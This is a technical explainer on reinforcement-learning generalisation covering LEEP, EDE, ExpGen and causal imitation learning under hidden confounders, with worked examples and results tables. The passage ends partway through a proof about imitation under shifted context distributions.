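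Suppose an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. It receives a reward of -1 for each wrong guess, and the episode ends after the first correct guess or after 20 guesses. The picture is new, and based on the training pictures, it shows a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1.

| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
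| Guess "shirt" every time | 8 |
| Guess at random, with equal chances | 2 |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed chances | 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

An agent that always guesses "shirt" is wrong 40% of the time and then uses up all 20 guesses, so it makes an average of $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ wrong guesses. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely makes one wrong guess if the picture shows a coat and two if it shows a dress, for an average of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. To do this, the agent must remember what it has tried. Without a memory, it does best by choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability of being right, which here gives 0.47 for "shirt", 0.33 for "coat" and 0.19 for "dress".

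If the agent had only one guess, "shirt" would be the best choice, as in ordinary image classification. On a training picture whose label the agent has learned, naming that label immediately incurs no penalty. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn what to do after a wrong guess.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, to play this game with 10,000 pictures of clothing. On a new picture, the trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. They compared it with one agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones.

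### What goes wrong with simpler fixes

Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in nearly all versions of the environment and still generalise badly. In their example, the agent can either stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. Switching earns 1 per step in version A but loses more than that in version B. Suppose that B has a probability of 1% and the loss there is 199. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, but it earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$ per step on average. Choosing at random earns −0.5, and always staying earns 0.

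The best policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in some version. This would happen if the two versions were equally likely and there were a second way of switching. One way would earn 1 in the first version and lose 2 in the second, and the other would do the reverse. Each would lose 0.5 per step on average, so an agent without memory should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either version.

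Adding randomness everywhere isn't a general solution either, because an agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Suppose an agent has to make 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and the goal is either at the far left or at the far right. It should choose at random once and then keep going the same way, which succeeds half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the 19 later choices, its chance of success falls to about 7%.

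Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, approximates this. It trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the training levels, and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four is likely to take, so it acts more randomly where the four differ. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. When both were trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started with, but LEEP's didn't. Ghosh and colleagues concede that four policies are a crude stand-in for all the versions that fit the data.

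### How similar do environments have to be?

A policy that works across many environments may exist but take too many trials to find. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, asked what the environments must have in common for an agent to find such a policy efficiently.

In their setting, the environments share the same states and actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and its total reward is at most 1. The policy sees only the state, which doesn't reveal the environment. Suppose that for any state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the probabilities of the next state by at most $\xi_{tr}$ (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event). A classical result then limits how much the value of any policy can differ between them:

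$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

When $H = 100$ and the environments have identical transitions, rewards that differ by at most 0.0001 lead to values that differ by at most 0.01, so an agent can solve one environment and use the same policy in the others. But if the rewards differ by 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible values.

Malik and colleagues prove that generalisation can be extremely expensive in the second case, even under assumptions that seem to make it easy:

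- The environments have identical, deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ by an amount on the order of $1/H$.
- A single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state.
- The learner has an efficient algorithm for solving any one environment, and a simple linear policy is enough to solve it.
- The learner can sample environments for free and try any action in any state without having to walk there first.

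There are still sets of environments where any algorithm needs on the order of $\min(|\mathcal{A}|^H, 2^d)$ trials to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about $10^{15}$ trials. The proof uses a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end. Small differences in reward are enough to hide the one path that works in every environment, so the learner has to try nearly every path. Even if the agent can practise in the test environment, it may still need exponentially many training trials to get by with less practice than it would need starting from scratch.

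The problem becomes tractable under the stronger condition that one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from every state, not just from the starting state. Suppose that going left leads to two doors, with a reward of 1 behind the first door in environment 1 and behind the second in environment 2. The best possible result after going left is 1 in each environment, so going left looks excellent on average. But a policy that can't tell the environments apart must pick a door without knowing where the reward is, and earns only 0.5 on average. The stronger condition rules out this case because no single policy is nearly optimal in both environments once the agent has gone left.

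Malik and colleagues' algorithm can therefore build a policy one step at a time. At each step it samples $n$ environments, tries every action in each, adds an estimate of the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. For a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, plus terms for imperfect estimates and a shared policy that is only nearly optimal, it needs

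$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

With 10 steps, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 74,000 environments per step. That is a lot for such a small problem, but the number grows only with the square of $H$. The guarantee also requires all environments to share the same deterministic transitions, which Malik and colleagues call very restrictive in practice.

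The impossibility result shows that generalisation isn't guaranteed even when environments look similar and each is easy to solve. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the good scores in CoinRun, where nobody designed the levels to hide a shared solution.

### EDE: exploring throughout training

The CoinRun agents did better on new levels when they acted more randomly. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) tested whether more deliberate exploration would help further.

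They began with a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is in a neighbouring corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of -0.04. In the test, the agent starts in a third corner, but the goal stays where it was. The agent keeps its Q-values in a table with a separate entry for each cell and action, so it can't apply what it learned about one cell to a similar-looking one.

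Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the one that looks best. The UCB rule ("upper confidence bound") picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Actions the agent has rarely tried get a larger bonus.

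Both agents soon found the best route from the training start. From the test start, the UCB agent reliably found the best route, while the $\varepsilon$-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely between runs. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings for each rule and reported the one with the best test results. The $\varepsilon$-greedy agent had spent too little time in the cells it later needed.

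A table of counts is useless when every image is different, so EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) instead estimates how much the agent still has to learn about an action. This is difficult in a contextual MDP because returns can vary for two reasons. The agent may have too little experience of a state, which more visits would fix, or the same observation may lead to different returns in different contexts, regardless of how often the agent visits.

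EDE separates the two with several copies of the network's final layers, each trained on different batches of experience. Each copy $i$ predicts a range of possible returns as a list of quantiles $\theta_{i1}, \theta_{i2}, \dots$ (the second of four quantiles, for example, lies in the lower middle of the range). The disagreement between copies about the same quantile measures the lack of experience:

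$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \operatorname{Var}_i\left[\theta_{ij}(s,a)\right]$$

If two copies both predict returns of 0 and 10, the outcome is uncertain but their predictions match, so $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = 0$ and there is no reason to explore. If one copy predicts 0 and 2 and the other predicts 4 and 6, each range is narrow but the two ranges differ, so $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = 4$.

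The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varphi_k\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$. Several workers collect experience in parallel with the same network, but each worker $k$ has its own exploration rate $\varphi_k$, so some explore a great deal while others mostly follow the best-known route. Without this variety, an agent that has learned a good policy would visit the rest of the level less and less often, and its network could lose what it had learned there.

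On Procgen, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. QR-DQN had previously been the best on Procgen among methods that act directly on Q-values. EDE's mean score was about level with that of IDAAC, the strongest PPO-based method in the comparison. Removing the different exploration rates lowered EDE's score, and removing the uncertainty bonus lowered it more. Exploring based on total uncertainty, without separating the two kinds, was significantly worse.

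Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same base algorithm with its original exploration method. PPO scored 4.6%, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0%. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%.

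These results show that exploration matters, but they don't show exactly how. Jiang and colleagues note that better exploration can speed up learning on the training levels, which by itself tends to raise test scores. Crafter can't separate this effect from generalisation to new worlds because it has no fixed training set. In the small grid, the agent could have walked to the starting position used in the test during training, whereas a Procgen agent can't walk from one level's layout to another's.

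### ExpGen: exploring when the policies disagree

EDE explores during training to improve the final policy. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the agent explore during the test, when it is uncertain which action to take.

Many earlier methods tried to make policies ignore irrelevant details such as background colours. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this can't be enough in Maze. They gave an agent a memory and hid the walls and the goal from it, which removed nearly every detail it could wrongly rely on. After training on 128 mazes, the agent solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. An agent like this can work out from its first few moves which training maze it is in and then follow a memorised route.

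Memorising is harder for an agent whose job is to see as much of the maze as possible. Zisselman and colleagues trained such agents by replacing the game's reward with

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar images from earlier in the same episode. The agent gets more reward when the current image differs from all the earlier ones. It even learns to avoid the cheese, because finding it would end the episode.

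With 200 training levels, these agents did almost as well in new levels as in old ones:

| Game | Generalisation gap when maximising the game's reward | Generalisation gap when exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

Zisselman and colleagues compared the trained agents with hand-written strategies, such as following one wall of the maze, and found that the agents explored nearly as well as possible on their training levels. These small gaps therefore don't come from exploring badly on every level.

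ExpGen combines an exploring policy with a group of policies trained on the game's reward. If the group agrees on an action, the agent takes it. If not, the exploring policy moves the agent somewhere else, where the group may agree again. When its policies disagree, LEEP takes random actions instead, which often leave the agent wandering around the same spot.

ExpGen found the cheese in 83% of new mazes after training on 200 levels, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. The normalised score, measured against the policy that sees nothing, roughly doubled from 0.32 to 0.66. ExpGen also succeeded in 74% of new Heist levels and, combined with IDAAC, had the best results on Procgen as a whole. These were records in June 2023, and later methods may have surpassed them.

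The policies trained on the game's reward still overfit, and ExpGen helps only when they choose different actions in situations where they would go wrong. The method also depends on exploration being low-risk. A wrong turn in a maze wastes a few steps, but a robot that tries unfamiliar movements on a patient can do harm before its policies agree again.

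## 2020 to 2021: when imitation works despite a hidden cause of the expert's actions

Suppose a hidden fair coin $U$ decides which of two actions pays. The expert sees the coin, plays $X = U$ and always earns 1. The recordings contain only the expert's actions, half of them 0 and half of them 1. An imitator that copies these frequencies without seeing the coin earns, on average,

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.5$$

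No other policy does better, since playing 1 with probability $p$ earns $p/2 + (1-p)/2$, which is always 0.5. More recordings wouldn't help either. There is only one decision, so there is no visitation shift, and the coin is fair both in the recordings and when the policy is used.

Now suppose action 1 always gives a reward and action 0 never does, but the expert still follows the coin. The expert and the imitator both earn 0.5 on average. The coin is still hidden, but it now affects the reward only through the action, so the imitator loses nothing by not seeing it. *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a general rule for distinguishing cases like this from those where the hidden cause makes imitation fail.

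### Causal diagrams and imitability

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A two-headed arrow marks an unobserved confounder of the two variables it joins. The diagram represents a model in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise. It shows which variables enter each function, but not the functions or the probabilities. The missing arrows are the strongest assumptions because each one rules out a direct influence.

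The data contain the expert's action $X$ and some other variables, but not the reward $Y$. The imitator's policy $\pi$ replaces the function that produced the expert's action, and everything else in the model stays the same. The resulting distribution of rewards is $P(y|\mathrm{do}(\pi))$.

The expert's performance is imitable if the distribution of the observed variables determines a policy $\pi$ such that

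$$P(y|\mathrm{do}(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the diagram. This requires the imitator to match the expert's whole distribution of rewards exactly. It doesn't require the expert to be good. But because nobody recorded the reward, the data alone can't show how much a policy earns, and matching a competent expert is a way to guarantee a decent result without measuring it.

### The criterion for one decision

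Zhang and colleagues call their test the π-backdoor criterion. It works as follows:

1. Delete all arrows that leave $X$. Any path still joining $X$ and $Y$ could make them go together without $X$ causing $Y$.
2. Look for a set $Z$ of variables, all available to the imitator before it acts, that blocks every remaining path.
3. If there is such a set, use the policy $\pi(x|z) = P(x|z)$, which copies how often the expert chose each action for each value of $Z$.

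Including a variable in $Z$ usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path unless $Z$ contains the collider or one of its effects.

If $Z$ blocks every path, then for a given $z$ the expert's choice contains no further information about the other causes of the reward. The rewards that follow when the expert happens to choose $x$ are then the same as when an imitator chooses it, so

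$$P(y) = \sum_{x,z} P(z)\,P(x|z)\,P(y|\mathrm{do}(x),z)$$

The imitator changes only the middle factor, and it replaces that factor with an identical one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that imitation can't be guaranteed if no such set exists. They construct a model in which the hidden variables are fair coins and every other variable is 1 when an odd number of its direct causes are 1. While the expert acts, each coin affects $Y$ by two routes that cancel out, so $Y$ is always 0. An imitator cuts one of these routes. $Y$ then depends on a coin that the imitator can't predict from anything it observes, so $Y$ is 0 only half the time, whatever the imitator does. The game at the start of this section is the smallest example, except that there the expert's constant outcome counts as a reward of 1.

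Only one set needs to be tested, the one containing all the available inputs that directly or indirectly influence the reward. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) points out that efficient algorithms exist for this kind of test.

### Two diagrams of the same road

Zhang and colleagues' main example uses drone recordings of cars on a highway. The data contain the speeds and positions of a driver's car and the car in front ($Z$), and the driver's acceleration ($X$). The driver also sees the front car's tail light ($L$), which the drone doesn't record.

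If the light directly affects how good an acceleration is, the diagram has an arrow from $L$ to $Y$. The path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ then stays open, because the imitator can't observe $L$, and the criterion fails. In an example where every variable is 0 or 1, the right action is 1 if $Z$ and $L$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The driver always takes the right action and gets a reward of 1. A clone observes $Z$, but $L$ is equally likely to match it or not, so the clone gets 0.5 on average. The criterion fails in the same way for the nurse's recordings, with her patients' pain in place of the light.

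If the light influences the driver but affects the reward only through the acceleration, there is no arrow from $L$ to $Y$. The remaining back-door paths, $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ and $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, are both blocked by conditioning on $Z$. An imitator that copies $P(x|z)$ therefore matches the driver's performance, even though the driver's reactions to the light appear as random variation in its data.

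A hidden input is also harmless if the imitator can observe what determines it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who responds to car horns, which a self-driving car with only cameras can't hear. In this example, the horns depend entirely on the traffic in front, behind and to the side. A car that sees all three can earn the driver's full reward of 1, but without the side cameras it earns 0.5.

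### An input that the imitator should ignore

In a third version of the highway, the recordings also show whether a car on the left brakes ($W$). The tail light and the weather, which is hidden, both influence this braking, and the weather also affects the reward. $W$ is therefore a collider on the path from $X$ through $L$ and $W$ to $Y$. An imitator passes the test if it uses $Z$ alone but fails if it also uses $W$.

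A simpler version without $Z$ shows why. The light $L$ and the weather $U$ are each 1 with probability 0.62. The driver plays $X = L$, the other car brakes only if both are 1, and the reward is 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ. The driver earns 0.47 on average, and so does a clone that ignores the other car's braking, $W$. A clone that uses $W$ earns 0.29. When the other car doesn't brake, $L$ and $U$ can't both be 1, so the driver gets the reward every time it plays 1. The clone that uses $W$ plays 1 equally often in that situation, but independently of the weather, so it sometimes plays 1 when $U$ is also 1 and gets no reward. Causal confusion also involves a harmful extra input, but here the harm would remain even with unlimited data from every situation.

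Zhang and colleagues tested this with car speeds from highD, a set of drone recordings from German highways. They trained each imitator as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. They then measured the L1 distance between the imitator's and the driver's reward distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 with $Z$ alone and 0.2937 with $Z$ and $W$.

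But only the speeds in this experiment were real. Zhang and colleagues simulated the weather, the other car's braking and the reward, and defined the hidden light from the difference between the two cars' speeds. They also used an automated search to choose underlying mechanisms that gave a large error. The experiment therefore shows that an extra input can make imitation this much worse, but not how often that happens on real roads.

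### When the probabilities permit what the diagram doesn't

Imitability requires a policy that works in every model with the same diagram, but the observed distribution rules out many of these models. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance practically imitable if one policy works in all the models that fit both the diagram and the distribution.

In their example, the action influences $W$, $W$ influences the reward, and a hidden variable influences both the action and the reward. The criterion fails. Suppose, though, that

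$$X = U_X \oplus U_Y, \qquad W = X \oplus U_W, \qquad Y = W \oplus U_Y$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are each 1 with probability 0.9, and $U_W$ is 1 with probability 0.1. The expert then earns 0.82. Always playing 0 also earns 0.82, while always playing 1 earns 0.18. An imitator can therefore match the expert by always playing 0. If it copied the expert's frequencies instead, it would play 0 only 82% of the time and earn $0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$.

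Exact imitation isn't always desirable. If $U_X$ were 1 with probability 0.7, the expert would earn 0.66. An imitator would have to play 0 exactly 75% of the time to match that, but would earn 0.82 by always playing 0. In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders* (2020), one reviewer objected that the definitions are too strict because people usually want a high reward rather than one identical to the expert's.

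These calculations need data on the reward. When it is missing, an observed variable $S$ can stand in for it if the action influences the reward only through $S$. A policy that gives $S$ the same distribution as in the expert's data then does the same for the reward. If the action influences $S$ only through $W$, and the hidden confounder affects $X$ and $S$ but not $W$, the effect of an action on $S$ follows from the front-door formula:

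$$P(s|\mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_w P(w|x) \sum_{x'} P(s|x',w)\,P(x')$$

The first factor is the effect of the action on $W$. The inner sum is the effect of $W$ on $S$, averaged over the expert's actions to remove the confounder's influence. With two actions, the imitator has to play 1 with a probability $\alpha$ that solves

$$\alpha\,P(s|\mathrm{do}(1)) + (1-\alpha)\,P(s|\mathrm{do}(0)) = P(s)$$

This works only if $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, which it did in about half of 100,000 randomly generated models of this kind. The average L1 distance was 0.0016 for the causal method and 0.0147 for copying the expert's frequencies, so copying was also fairly accurate in a typical random model.

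In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced $W$ with images of handwritten zeros and ones. This made the sums in the formula impractical, so they trained GANs to reproduce the observed distribution and searched for a policy inside the learned model. The distance was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for copying. They discarded 3 of the 16 runs because training had collapsed.

### Several decisions in a row

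Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to sequences of decisions, where checking each decision separately can give the wrong answer in either direction.

Suppose there are two hidden coins. The expert's first action copies the first coin. A signal $Z$ then shows whether the coins differ, and the second action copies the signal. The reward is 1 if the two actions differ when the second coin is 1, or agree when it is 0. The expert always gets a reward of 1. An imitator has to guess the first action, and because it doesn't know the first coin, it can't use the signal to infer the second. Its average reward is 0.5. This case still passes an older test for sequences of actions, the sequential backdoor criterion. The test doesn't account for the imitator's need to use $Z$ for its second action, which opens a path from the first coin through $Z$ and the second action to the reward.

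In other cases, a later action can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose the expert's first action matches a hidden coin flip, the second action repeats the first, and the reward is 1 if the second action matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The imitator sees the coin only after the first action. Its first action is wrong half the time, so if it repeats that action, as the expert did, its average reward is 0.5. But in the expert's data the second action always matches the coin, so an imitator that bases its second action on the coin always gets a reward of 1.

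The sequential π-backdoor criterion handles both cases by checking the actions from last to first. After finding suitable inputs for the last action, it redraws the diagram so that the imitator chooses that action from those inputs, then checks the previous action in the new diagram. An action passes if its inputs block the remaining paths, or if it no longer influences the reward. An unsuitable choice of inputs for a late action can make an earlier one fail, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kumor and colleagues' algorithm finds a working combination in polynomial time if one exists.

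That can still be slow. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) needed 4.1 hours to compute the inputs for a task of 2,000 steps. They cut this to a few seconds by analysing a short window of steps and reusing the result, which is valid if hidden influences fade quickly and the same mechanisms operate at every step.

The criterion is complete (sufficient and necessary). If it holds, copying the expert's action frequencies given the selected inputs matches the expert in every model with that diagram. If it fails, no method that relies on the diagram and the observed data can guarantee a match, because the method will fail in at least one such model. Imitation may still succeed in the actual environment, which could be a model where the method works.

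Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and measured the average gap between the expert's and the imitator's expected reward:

| Diagram | Inputs chosen by the sequential criterion | All observed variables | Only the expert's own inputs, where observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed variable is misleading | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| The imitator needs a variable that the expert didn't use | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
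| The second action can repair the first | 0.04% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Imitation isn't guaranteed | Reports failure | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The criterion led to a good choice in every case, but all the gaps were small. In both papers, the large losses occur only in models designed to produce them.

### Where the diagram comes from

All these guarantees assume that the diagram is correct. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that anyone would have such a diagram in most real applications, particularly one that includes hidden confounders. Another objected that the diagram must also show what influences the reward, and that someone who knows this could perhaps write down a reward function instead of using imitation. Kumor and colleagues accept that the imitator must supply the diagram, but argue that any agent facing hidden variables needs some extra knowledge of this kind.

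The two highway diagrams differ only in the arrow from the tail light to the reward, and the recordings contain neither variable. No data on speeds, positions and accelerations can distinguish the diagrams, yet a clone matches the driver under one and may lose half the reward under the other. Tagor and colleagues still list wrong or unknown diagrams as an open problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses instrumental variables, which do not require a full diagram but do require stronger assumptions about the confounding.

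Imitability is also defined with the expert and the imitator in the same model, with the same probabilities for the hidden variables. Changing these probabilities matters for some variables and not for others. In an example from Tagor and colleagues, a robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds three quarters of the time, and an exposed one, which succeeds only when there is no wind. The expert can't observe the wind and takes whichever route it happens to be facing. The imitator doesn't know which way it is facing, but it has a compass that the wind deflects.

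| Policy | Success when wind blows 25% of the time, as in the recordings | Success when wind blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that uses the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |

The clone without the compass keeps up with the expert because the wind never influenced the expert's choice. In a simulated maze with a similar compass, after the wind changed, a four-legged robot trained by cloning reached the goal in 77.9% of runs without the compass and in none with it. For three other imitation methods, the versions with and without the compass performed about equally well before the change, so a test under the training conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem. Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent visitation shift, however. In a larger maze, the clone without the compass succeeded in 39.8% of runs, compared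 with 55.9% for the expert.

A change in the hidden cause of the expert's own actions, by contrast, can stop the imitator from matching the expert, even though the diagram stays the same and still passes the test. In the harmless coin example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Suppose the coin comes up 1 in 80% of the recordings but in only 20% of cases in use. The imitator still plays 1 in 80% of cases and gets an average reward of 0.8, while an expert who followed the coin would now get 0.2. If action 0 were rewarded instead, the imitator would get 0.2 and the expert 0.8.

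## 2021: imitation when hidden contexts are distributed differently at deployment

An imitator that can't see the coin guiding the expert can't adjust when the coin's odds change. Letting it see the coin doesn't solve this, because it can't learn from the recordings how the expert responded to the coin. The recordings contain only the expert's actions, so they show how often the expert played 1, but not whether the coin had come up 1 or 0 each time.

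Tennenholtz and colleagues study imitators in this position, with any kind of context in place of the coin.

### What the learner knows

The context now has two distributions. $\rho_e(c)$ is the share of the expert's episodes that had context $c$, and $\rho_o(c)$ is the share in the online environment, where the learner practises and will later be deployed. The learner can act online without limit, so it can measure $\rho_o$ and learn how its actions change the state in each context. It never receives a reward and has no access to $\rho_e$. The expert acts optimally.

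In the nurse example, the robot can ask each of its own patients about pain, so it soon knows how many of them are in pain, but it doesn't know how many of the nurse's patients were.

Zhang and colleagues studied a different case, where the imitator never sees the hidden variable but the probabilities stay the same. Here the imitator sees the variable, and only the way the context is drawn changes in the online environment. The transitions, the rewards and the right action in each context do not change.

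The learner wants a policy $\pi(a|s,c)$ with the highest possible value online:

$$v_o(\pi) = \sum_c \rho_o(c) \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a|c)\, r(s,a,c)$$

This is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value does too. $v_e(\pi)$ is the same sum with $\rho_e$ in place of $\rho_o$.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that recordings don't determine a policy's expected reward when the reward function is unknown. Imitators therefore match the expert instead. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a learner with the expert's state-action distribution gets the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the reward function is. If the reward also depends on the context, the learner has to match the expert within each context, but the recordings show only the average over contexts.

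### The ambiguity set

The ambiguity set of the expert's policy $\pi^*$ contains every deterministic policy that matches this average:

$$\Upsilon_{\pi^*} = \left\{\pi' \text{ deterministic} : d^{\pi'}_{\rho_o}(s,a) = d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\right\}$$

The left side is what the learner would produce online, and the right side is what the data show.

Suppose first that the contexts have the same distribution in the expert data and at deployment, so $\rho_e = \rho_o$. The set then contains the expert's policy if that policy is deterministic. In the three-state example, where the agent moves from A to either B or C and the contexts are equally likely, the set also contains the reversed policy, which always goes to the state without the reward.

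By Theorem 1, the data can't narrow the set any further. For any member $\pi_0$, there is a reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what $\pi_0$ would do and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, $\pi_0$ is optimal, and the expert's policy is not optimal if it ever acts differently from $\pi_0$ in a state it visits. An expert who followed $\pi_0$ would have produced the same state-action distribution as the actual expert. A learner that knows neither the reward nor the contexts therefore has no grounds for preferring one member to another.

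The theorem concerns state-action distributions, but whole episodes sometimes contain more information. Suppose every episode passes through the same two junctions, and the expert turns left at both in context 1 and right at both in context 2. If the contexts are equally common, a policy that turns left then right in context 1, and right then left in context 2, has the same state-action distribution as the expert. No recorded episode mixes the two directions, so the episodes rule out this policy, but not the complete reversal, which turns right twice in context 1 and left twice in context 2.

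### Choosing from the set

Since any member might be the worst, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest choosing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The expected value of this mixture is the average of the members' values. If a share $\alpha$ of the members are optimal, Proposition 1 follows directly:

$$v_o(\bar\pi) \ge \alpha\, v^* + (1-\alpha) \min_{\pi \in \Upsilon_{\pi^*}} v_o(\pi)$$

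Here $\bar\pi$ is the mixture and $v^*$ is the best possible value. In the example with two junctions, the set's four members are the expert's policy, its reversal, and two policies that are each right at only one junction. If each correct turn counts equally, the mixture earns half of what the expert earns. The guarantee is only a quarter, because it counts the two half-right policies as no better than the reversal.

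When the mixture is written as a single policy, its action probabilities in each state are a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with more weight on members that visit that state more often in the current context.

This keeps the learner from always following the worst member, but the benefit can be small. In the three-state example with equally common contexts, the mixture earns half of the expert's reward, the same as a clone that ignores the context.

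Finding all the members can also take a long time. Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's distribution while differing as much as possible from those it has already found. It stops when it finds a policy it already has. In theory, if this difference is given a suitable weight, the algorithm needs one round for each member. But there can be many members. If the expert makes a single choice between two actions in 20 equally common contexts, and takes each action in ten of them, there are 184,756 ways to pick the ten contexts, and all of them fit the data.

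### When the context frequencies differ

Once $\rho_e$ and $\rho_o$ can differ, imitation first requires that every context that occurs online also occurred in the expert's data. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume this support condition throughout. If the robot's ward admits patients with an injury that none of the nurse's patients had, the robot can't learn from her recordings what she would have done for them.

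The condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose that context 1, where the reward is at B, made up 70% of the expert's episodes in the three-state example but makes up only 30% online. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the data show a share of 0.63 for B and 0.27 for C. An agent at A has four deterministic policies to choose from. Online, they have the following shares and values, with a reward of 1 for each step in the right state:

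| Policy | Share of time in B | Share of time in C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's: B in context 1, C in context 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Reversed: C in context 1, B in context 2 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Always C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Only the reversed policy matches the data, and its reward is always zero. The expert's policy gets the maximum reward but isn't in the ambiguity set. Picking one of the four policies at random, without using the data, would give an average reward of 0.45.

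The same thing would happen to the robot if 70% of the nurse's movements were slow because 70% of her patients were in pain. In a ward where 30% of patients are in pain, the robot would match her 70% by moving slowly with the patients who feel fine and quickly with those in pain.

If the contexts are equally common online, no deterministic policy matches the data, and the ambiguity set is empty. The expert's policy and the reversed one both spend 0.45 of the time in each of B and C, so they are equally far from the data.

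The data could have come from either the expert's policy with context 1 in 70% of episodes or the reversed policy with context 1 in 30%. Whatever the mix of contexts online, one of these policies receives the full reward and the other receives none.

If the learner also knew that context 1 made up 70% of the expert's episodes, only the expert's policy would fit. So a hospital that deleted its patients' pain records could still make the recordings far more useful by reporting how many patients had been in pain. This wouldn't help if exactly half had been, because both policies would still fit.

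### Catastrophic imitation

Theorem 2 turns this example into a general result. It covers problems where the transitions are the same in every context and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that there are then two expert policies with these properties:

- For some pair of context distributions, the two policies produce the same data.
- Each policy is optimal under one reward function and the worst possible under the other policy's reward function.

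The proof is short when there is one state, two contexts and two actions. Let the straight policy take action 1 in context 1 and action 2 in context 2, and let the crossed policy do the opposite. Suppose a share $q$ of the recorded actions are action 1, where $0 < q < 1$.

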